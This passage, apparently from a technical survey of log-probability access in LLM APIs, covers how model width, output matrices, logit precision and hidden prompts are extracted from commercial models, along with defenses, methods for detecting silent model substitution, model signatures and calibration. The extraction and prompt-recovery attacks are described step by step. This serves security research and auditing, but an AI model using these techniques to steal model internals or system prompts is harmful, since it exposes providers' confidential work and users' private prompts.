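With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tried the method on five closed models available on January 1, 2024. They used logit bias to recover the scores, as the previous section describes.

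| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked for the two GPT-3.5 figures to stay private. Carlini and colleagues extracted the output matrices of ada and babbage only, and later deleted the data.

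They also identified the type of normalization in ada and babbage. LayerNorm, a common type, removes a dimension from the internal vector, and a learned offset then restores it. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts cancels the offset, so the measured width falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm, the main alternative. The width fell for both models, which points to LayerNorm.

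Finlayson and colleagues independently published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 distributions from version 0125 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit, since corrupted outputs can only add dimensions, and guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, a power of two. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference.

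OpenAI has never confirmed this estimate, and the argument from powers of two is weak. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. A width of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fit the observed drop without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. The widths that OpenAI confirmed privately belonged to other versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, so even publishing them might not settle the question.

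### From width to parameter count

Finlayson and colleagues went on to guess that GPT-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. The width alone doesn't fix the number. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a formula for models built like LLaMA. Leaving out a negligible term, it is

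$$P \approx 2vh + L\,(2 + 2r + 3m)\,h^2$$

where L is the number of layers. The other two quantities are design ratios: r compares the number of key-value heads with the number of attention heads, and m compares the width of the feed-forward block inside each layer with h. Typical values are r = 0.25 and m = 3.5. With a width of 4,096 and 128,000 tokens, the formula gives 8.0 billion parameters for 32 layers, but 4.5 billion for 16 layers and 15.0 billion for 64.

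Mixture-of-experts models widen the range further. They have several feed-forward blocks in each layer and send each token through only a few. Eight blocks per layer would raise the 32-layer total to about 47 billion without changing the width. A change in width shows that the provider has changed the model, but not how much its size has changed.

Ellis and colleagues also estimated widths without logit bias or a top-k list, using only the log-probability of each sampled token. They built prompts from unusual character sequences, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, which made the model's next-token distribution flatter than usual. They sampled each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2, then kept a set of prompts and a set of tokens such that every token had appeared at least once for every prompt. The log-probabilities of these tokens form a complete matrix for the singular-value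 method.

On 32 open-weight models, the average error was 23%. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, possibly because even this many samples did not reveal all the dimensions.

To come within 30% of the true width, the method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method of lowering one hidden token at a time. It needed a median of about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million.

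Ellis and colleagues used response times to estimate the missing depth. For long prompts, the time to the first token grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. They fitted this relation to models they knew and applied it to others. Given an accurate width, their estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. They ran all the models themselves, so the timings don't reflect the varying traffic and hardware of a commercial service.

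### Reading the number format

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) showed that a single request for 20 log-probabilities is also enough to reveal the number format in which the server holds the logits. The two formats that matter most here are FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and BF16, which uses 16 and so has only 65,536 possible values.

The server subtracts the same 32-bit constant from every logit at a position, which hides the coarse steps between BF16 logits. To test for BF16, the method tries every BF16 value as the first token's logit. Each guess implies a value for the constant, which the method adds to the other 19 log-probabilities. If all the results are BF16 values, apart from a small rounding error, the format is very probably BF16. The method tests the coarser 8-bit formats first and reports FP32 if none of the standard formats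 fits.

The post *precision extraction* gives an example with log-probabilities of -1.0124 and -2.3718. Adding 3.1374 to each produces 2.125 and 0.7656, which are both BF16 values, allowing for rounding. Finding this constant also recovers the logits' overall level, which the log-probabilities would not reveal if the logits had full 32-bit precision.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each closed model. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to use FP32 logits. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions appeared to use BF16, with at least 97% of prompts agreeing for each model. The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results, because if a server rescales BF16 logits in 32-bit arithmetic before the softmax, the coarse steps disappear and the method wrongly reports FP32. All of these results apply only to the logits, and other layers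 may use different formats.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Morris and colleagues found that their method for reconstructing a hidden prompt from one next-token distribution worked poorly unless it had almost all of that distribution. Even with the full distribution, the method had trouble with names. In one case it recovered the form of the question but replaced John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

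The low-rank structure makes it practical to use more than one distribution. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) reduced each distribution to slightly more than h log-probabilities, which contain the same information as the full list. For GPT-3.5-turbo, using Finlayson and colleagues' raw estimate of h, this means about 4,600 values instead of 100,277. The distributions for 21 consecutive tokens of a reply would therefore require fewer values than one full distribution.

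Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from such sequences. On the chat version of Llama-2 7B, it recovered 51% of test prompts exactly, compared with 23% for Morris and colleagues' best version. For coding instructions, the rate was 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which worked from the text of replies.

Most of the gain came from the additional tokens. With one distribution per prompt, the compressed version recovered 24%, about the same as before. Some parts of the prompt may not affect the reply until later tokens, so later distributions can contain details missing from the first.

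The method did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 33% of test prompts and 22% of coding instructions. It recovered only 5% of a set of human-written requests to an assistant. Nazir and colleagues suspect that more thorough safety and instruction training makes prompts harder to recover.

### Defenses and their costs

The simplest defense is to remove logit bias. This stops Carlini and colleagues' method and leaves only much more expensive ones, such as Ellis and colleagues' sampling method. But developers then lose every use described in the previous section, from banning words to Cohen and colleagues' learned logit biases.

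Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list. Users could still ban tokens, which is the most common use of logit bias, but could not promote them. If the API also returns a top-k list and the server calculates it after removing the banned tokens, a user can ban the top few and see the next ones. Repeating this would expose as many tokens as the block-list can hold, so the provider would need to limit the block-list's length or calculate the log-probabilities before applying the ban.

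A provider could also allow logit bias and log-probabilities separately but forbid them in the same request. Developers could then steer a reply or measure confidence, but could not boost two labels and read their probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this restriction makes extraction about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the extra cost may only apply once, because after someone publishes a model's image, others can recover full distributions with far fewer requests.

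Rate limits would have to apply to each prompt. If one request yields five scores and the provider allows 200 biased requests per prompt, users get at most 1,000 scores per prompt and can't identify a width above 1,000. The limit must not depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. Because one person can open many accounts, the provider would also need to combine all users' records, which is a privacy risk. Providers could also use software to detect suspicious patterns of requests, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often evaded similar systems.

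#### Adding noise to the logits

Adding noise hides the hidden dimension only if the noise has the right structure. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of noise on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Fresh noise in every reply fails because a user can average it away by repeating the request, which took about 40 repetitions in their tests. Adding the same noise to every prompt's logits raises the rank of the logit matrix by at most one. Multiplying all the logits for a prompt by one random factor doesn't change the rank, and it made the output much worse.

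Boyle and colleagues also tried sorting random noise into the same order as the logits, so that adding it would not change which tokens ranked highest. This failed because the sorted noise, surprisingly, showed a drop at the model's true width even without the logits. The order of the tokens had carried the low-dimensional structure into the noise.

Noise did hide the width when it differed between prompts but stayed the same when a prompt was repeated. Boyle and colleagues generated this noise from the model's internal vector and a secret key. They also tested a version that first scales the logits by a random factor and applies the softplus function, which squeezes negative values toward zero but preserves the order of all values. The table gives some of their results. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how unlikely the generated text is under another model, so lower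 values are better. The last column gives the share of probability that the change moves between tokens.

| Change to the logits | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise on 25% of tokens | 55.28% | 3.58 | 14% |
| 1 added to 25% of tokens | 54.61% | 3.73 | 18% |
| 3 added to 10% of tokens | 44.75% | 6.43 | 47% |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% of tokens | 56.55% | 3.37 | 50% |

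The softplus version looks best on accuracy and perplexity because it largely preserves the order of the likeliest tokens. But it moves half of the probability, so the returned log-probabilities no longer describe the original model. Users who only want text would hardly notice, but the values would be badly distorted for anyone measuring confidence or training another model. The evidence for its security is also limited, since Boyle and colleagues report only that their own attempts to break it failed.

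Much weaker noise is enough to protect the number format. Zhang and colleagues say that adding random noise to the returned log-probabilities blocks their method entirely. The server can add the noise after choosing the token, so it need not affect the text. For hidden prompts, Morris and colleagues consider a defense foolproof only if the server returns text alone and always chooses the most likely token. Users would then lose both log-probabilities and varied replies.

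#### Changing the output layer

Changing how a model computes its logits can remove the low-rank structure. Carlini and colleagues describe an output layer that expands the internal vector to more numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the result by a second matrix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second matrix alone would need more than 10 billion weights, which is more than all of LLaMA 7B has. Finlayson and colleagues mention existing designs that avoid the problem more efficiently, but a provider would have to train a new model to use them.

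A provider can also disguise the width of a finished model by adding columns to the output matrix and feeding them random numbers. These numbers are small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough to make the added columns look like real dimensions. Outsiders can then no longer trust the width they measure. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

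### A leak or a means of accountability

Carlini and colleagues treat the finding as a security flaw. They see no immediate practical harm in someone learning a model's last layer, but the layer was the first precise information anyone had extracted from a deployed transformer, and it might help with other attacks. They discovered the method in 2020 and saw no real use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. Providers that had never offered logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues conclude that companies should consider security even when they design minor API settings.

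Finlayson and colleagues think the same access is better seen as a feature, because customers could find out if a company quietly replaced its model with a narrower one. The output layer's image can also serve as a signature for checking whether a company is selling someone else's open-weight model. They argue that competitors would gain little, because knowing the width would not give them the full output matrix or improve their own models.

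Opinions on prompt recovery are similarly divided. A hidden prompt may contain private information or a company's own work, but Morris and colleagues argue that secret prompts make models harder to evaluate and regulate. Nazir and colleagues add that recovering prompts could help detect malicious ones.

The case for accountability is weaker where simpler checks are enough. Chauvin and colleagues can detect that a model has changed from the average log-probabilities of a single output token, without logit bias or full distributions. The image would help show what kind of change occurred. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers, whereas a new image means the output matrix has changed.

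## Detecting changes in a served model

Developers who build on a model API usually choose a specific version and expect it to stay the same, but they have no direct way to check. Without changing the model's name, a provider can fine-tune it, edit a hidden prompt, or switch to a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and costs less to run. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. Grok, xAI's model, ran on X with an altered hidden prompt three times in 2025, and xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that regulators have the same problem as developers, because the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use.

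A user may want to know whether an endpoint (one provider's offering of one model) has changed since last week, or whether it serves the advertised model. Detecting a change requires only earlier output from the same endpoint, but verifying the model requires output from a trusted copy of it.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes in a served model with a method they call logprob tracking. The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for a single output token, and records the top-k log-probabilities. The auditor does this N times in each of two periods and compares the results.

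The lists may not all contain the same tokens. When a token is missing from a list, the auditor fills the gap with the lowest value on that list, because the missing token's log-probability can't be higher. The next step is to average each token's values within each period. If n different tokens appeared in total, and the averages for token i are ā_i in the first period and ā_i' in the second, the test statistic is

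$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}_i'\right|$$

Suppose k = 2 and there is one request per period. The first request returns -0.42 for A and -1.42 for B, and the second returns -0.60 for A and -1.30 for C. B is missing from the second period and is assigned -1.30, while C is missing from the first and is assigned -1.42. The differences for A, B and C are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.12, so S = 0.14. The true differences for B and C may be much larger, so filling the gaps this way tends to understate a change.

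Because log-probabilities vary between identical requests, S is above zero even if the model has not changed. A permutation test estimates how large S would be from this noise alone. The auditor pools all 2N replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is at least as large as the original. If the model is the same in both periods, the "before" and "after" labels are interchangeable, so the original S should look like the values from the random splits.

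### Sensitivity and cost

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model. Some variants are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have a share of their weights removed, from about a thousandth to all of them. The team applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

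They compared logprob tracking with two methods that need only text. One compares the accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares the wording of longer replies. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

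| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |

The costs are for GPT-4.1 and assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour. Each test uses ten replies per prompt from each period, so collecting a full new sample takes ten hours. An auditor who wanted ten new replies per prompt every hour would pay about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking, which is still far less than the alternatives.

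The intervals for logprob tracking and the MMLU questions overlap, so the overall difference in their accuracy is uncertain. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when a model had lost about a thousandth of its weights, the smallest share in the benchmark. The MMLU test needed a loss of a sixteenth, and model equality testing needed a loss of half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

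All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small low-rank correction to them. For the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and even 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as a single full step. Chauvin and colleagues explain this geometrically. If a full update has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, its best approximation of rank r has the size

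$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$$

which can't exceed the size of the full update. They used r = 8. They also used the same learning rate, one millionth, for both kinds of fine-tuning. Developers usually train LoRA at much higher rates, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these.

### Changes at commercial providers

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers, sending each one a request every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

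| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of tracking | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
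| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the difference. But if the Azure, xAI and OpenAI endpoints all served closed models, open-weight models also changed more often, about 1.1 times per endpoint-year compared with about 0.27 for closed models. At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, but the study found none.

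Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what caused them. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were probably only 35 separate events.

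The study may also have missed many changes. S exceeds 1.0 only if log-probabilities move by more than 1 on average, meaning the typical token becomes at least 2.7 times more or less likely. The benchmark's sensitivity to one step of fine-tuning therefore doesn't apply to these results, and the count of zero for OpenAI rules out only large changes.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Many endpoints return no log-probabilities, so their users have to work from text. Gao and colleagues' model equality testing compares two sets of replies to the same prompts. For two replies y and y', it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

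$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_i'\}$$

The test then checks whether replies from the same source match each other more often than replies from different sources do. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and limited each reply to 50 tokens. With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the rate at which it detects real changes) of 77.4%. These changes included quantization and watermarking, which alter a model more than most TinyChange variants do. That probably explains much of the gap between this result and the AUC of 0.670.

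In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 as different, and each audit cost less than $1. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5-turbo was. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers of closed models. At one reseller, the replies from "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions.

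Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got weaker results when they tried to detect a model substitution that the provider was hiding. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from its 8-bit version's, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Model equality testing could detect 8-bit versions of larger models, but it failed when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the substitute.

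*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of catching such mixing. Suppose a provider sends a share ε of requests to a substitute, and the auditor can recognize a share q of the substitute's replies. To keep the chance of missing the substitute below δ, the auditor needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and half of the substitute's replies are recognizable, 60 requests give a 95% chance of catching it. If only a tenth are recognizable, the number rises to 300. Tests on a small Qwen3 model showed that an auditor can detect 4-bit quantization, but only with suitable prompts.

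#### Prompts with two equally likely answers

A different choice of prompt makes text-only tests much more sensitive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place, which they call border inputs. If the logits of two leading tokens differ by Δ, the probability of the higher one at temperature T is

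$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

when no other token is close. In a tie, each token has a probability of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.01, raising one logit by just 0.05 lifts that token's probability to 0.993, so the answers go from mixed to almost uniform. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 1, the same shift would have no visible effect.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and server noise make ties common enough for this to work, although exact ties should be extremely rare. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Later checks need only three answers to each input.

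On an expanded version of TinyChange, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement, a kind of confirmation the logprob study lacked. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

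In a separate search of 131 endpoints, which excluded the more expensive ones, at most 78% had a usable border input. The method also requires access to the first token the model generates, so it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints where the API hid the model's reasoning.

#### Identifying a model by its favorite answers

A model's answers to simple questions can also help identify it. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and each tends to prefer certain numbers or colors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses these preferences to identify models from one-token answers, without log-probabilities. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these preferences to check relays, which resell access to other companies' models.

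One test sends five multiple-choice prompts, 250 requests in all, and compares the answers with stored answers from the official endpoint. It calculates a p-value for each prompt and combines them so that one very unusual result counts heavily. The detection rate was high across 240 pairings of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis.

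For some models, even a small change to the system prompt or sampling settings made the test reject the genuine model. A failed test therefore shows that the relay's output differs from the official endpoint's, but a hidden prompt could be the cause.

### Model signatures

With full distributions, an auditor can identify a model from a single output. As the previous section explains, a model's logits all lie in a subspace called its image. To check whether a model could have produced an output, the auditor measures the output's distance from that model's image. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with an output from a checkpoint of a small Pythia model, saved partway through training. The output fitted that checkpoint's image but not the images of the checkpoints just before and after it.

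The image can also give clues about the type of update. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update would change the image in a recognizable, low-rank way, though they leave the algorithm for future work. This would work only if the update changed the output matrix. The LoRA variants in TinyChange modify only attention layers, so their images would be the same as the original model's.

Anyone who has worked out a model's image can easily forge it by adjusting another model's outputs to fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter check based on the ellipsoid that normalization produces within the image. Someone who knows the ellipsoid can undo the stretching that turns a sphere into it, then check whether the resulting vector has a length of 1. The paper tests this on four open-weight models, adjusting each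 model's outputs to fit the others' images. The adjusted outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude.

Working out an unknown ellipsoid takes h(h + 3)/2 full outputs for a model of width h, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $151,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo. A rough extrapolation from much smaller models suggests that the calculation would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

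Because of this difficulty, the ellipsoid could act as a secret key. A provider could give it to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether the provider's model had produced a harmful reply. But the check covers one token position at a time, so someone could assemble a false reply from genuine outputs. It also requires at least h log-probabilities per position, while OpenAI's API returns at most 20 and no longer lets users obtain more with logit bias.

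Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, use only the ranking of tokens by probability. A narrow model can produce only some of the possible rankings. With seven tokens and a width of 3, a random output matrix allowed 352 of 5,040. For a real vocabulary, the fraction is so small that two different models will almost never share a full ranking.

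The ranking signature is sensitive to very small changes in a model's weights. The researchers took 100 full rankings from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, then trained it for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. They also proved that constructing a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any NP problem, though typical cases might be easier.

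A provider could publish such rankings without returning any probabilities, but the lists would have to be long. In one test, the top 2,481 tokens were needed to distinguish the base version of Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version. Full rankings, however, reveal an approximate copy of the output matrix. The researchers suggest a list as long as the model's width, which would disclose the width but protect the matrix.

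### Evading and obstructing the tests

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize an auditor's requests and answer only those with the original model. An hourly request containing only "x" would be easy to spot. The auditor can vary the prompt with little effect on detection accuracy, since the 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues tried, from 1.5 to 33 tokens long on average, differed by only about one percentage point in AUC. A provider could also store old log-probabilities and return them for common short prompts, but storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory. Chauvin and colleagues add that a company caught doing either would suffer more than one that merely failed to announce an update.

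Some changes don't affect the first token. A provider could shorten its replies at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely, and a one-token test would probably miss this.

Providers can also obstruct the test by rejecting requests for very short replies. On September 24, 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, began to fail unless they allowed at least 16 output tokens. OpenAI's own API still accepted a limit of one token. The error message used the Responses API's name for the setting, so OpenRouter may simply have switched to that API. If every reply used all 16 tokens, hourly tracking would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14.

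Withholding log-probabilities altogether is more effective. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software, but say providers can easily remove them. They suggest running models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program and weights it is using. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced throughput by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one. The provider has to set up the system, and users have to trust the chip maker.

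## Whether token probabilities match accuracy

Most developers who request log-probabilities want to know whether to trust an answer. But a token's probability measures how likely the model was to write that token, not how likely the answer is to be right. The two agree only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are right, and likewise at other levels.

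### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
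|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 43 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Weighting the gaps by the number of answers gives an ECE of 0.07. Over all 100 answers, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.76, so the model is overconfident by 0.05. This is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

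A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. If this model reported 0.76 for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Evaluators therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, for example with the AUC, which here is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score sharply. With two options, a probability of 0.9 on the right one scores 0.02, and 0.9 on the wrong one scores 1.62.

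### Building a confidence score from a top-k list

For a multiple-choice question, the developer can take the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to sum to 1:

$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

where T is the set of letters. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this for GPT-4o, whose API gave them only the top five tokens. Some letters were missing from the list, and they counted those as zero. They expected little effect, since the missing options are the least likely ones.

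For example, suppose a question has options A to D, and the API returns "A" at 0.60, "B" at 0.25, "A" with a leading space at 0.06, "The" at 0.04 and "(A" at 0.02. Counting C and D as zero gives A a confidence of 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. The tokens the API doesn't return share the remaining 0.03, and if all of it belonged to C and D, A's confidence would be 0.68. Splitting one answer among several tokens matters about as much here, since adding the other two forms of A raises its confidence from 0.71 to 0.73. As with labels boosted by logit bias, the rescaled figure also doesn't show how often the model would have replied with something else.

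Truncation is a bigger problem when there are many options. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) compares 30 models on decisions with up to 255 options, far more than a list of 20 tokens can hold. For open-weight models, it measures the probability of every label directly.

Another approach is to ask the model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of the two verdicts. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "True" and, separately, of all those that mean "False". Their certainty score is the difference between the two totals, unless the two most likely tokens mean the same thing, in which case the score is 1. This exception can badly overstate certainty. If "True" has 0.40, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.20 and "false" 0.15, the difference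 between the totals is 0.30, but the score is 1.

A developer can also ask the model whether its own answer is correct and read the probability of "yes". Both "yes" and "no" usually appear among the top k tokens, so truncation does little harm.

#### Longer answers

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer has 0.86 and a 20-token answer has 0.36, though the model was no less sure of any word. Averaging the log-probabilities corrects for length:

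$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t\right)$$

Both answers then score 0.95. But the average can be high even when the one token that matters has a low probability. If a year in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.3 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the average is 0.93, although the model would usually have given a different year.

Some scores use the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. A top-k list is not enough to compute this exactly. If the tokens outside the list hold 1% of the probability, they add about 0.05 nats to the entropy when one token holds all of it, and about 0.16 nats when 100,000 tokens share it equally.

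Neither the product nor the average accounts for different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each wording has only part of the total probability, so a low probability for one may reflect uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the fact. Requiring a fixed format helps. Otherwise, the developer has to sample several replies and group them by meaning.

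#### Ratings and G-Eval

Developers often ask a model to judge the quality of a text, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings tend to cluster on a few whole numbers, which makes it hard to rank similar texts. G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates an expected rating from the token probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

If one summary has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the ratings 3, 4 and 5, its probability-weighted score is 4.2. Another with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 3.8. A model that wrote only its most likely rating would give both a 4.

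A five-point scale fits in a list of five tokens only if no other token takes up a place, and a 100-point scale would not fit even in a list of 20. The expected rating can also mislead when the probability is split. If 1 and 5 each have a probability of 0.5, the expected rating is 3, which the model would never give. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) addresses this by using the whole surprisal curve over the scale and taking its entropy as a measure of uncertainty.

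### How training affects calibration

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported the same for the pretrained GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, but found that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made calibration worse.

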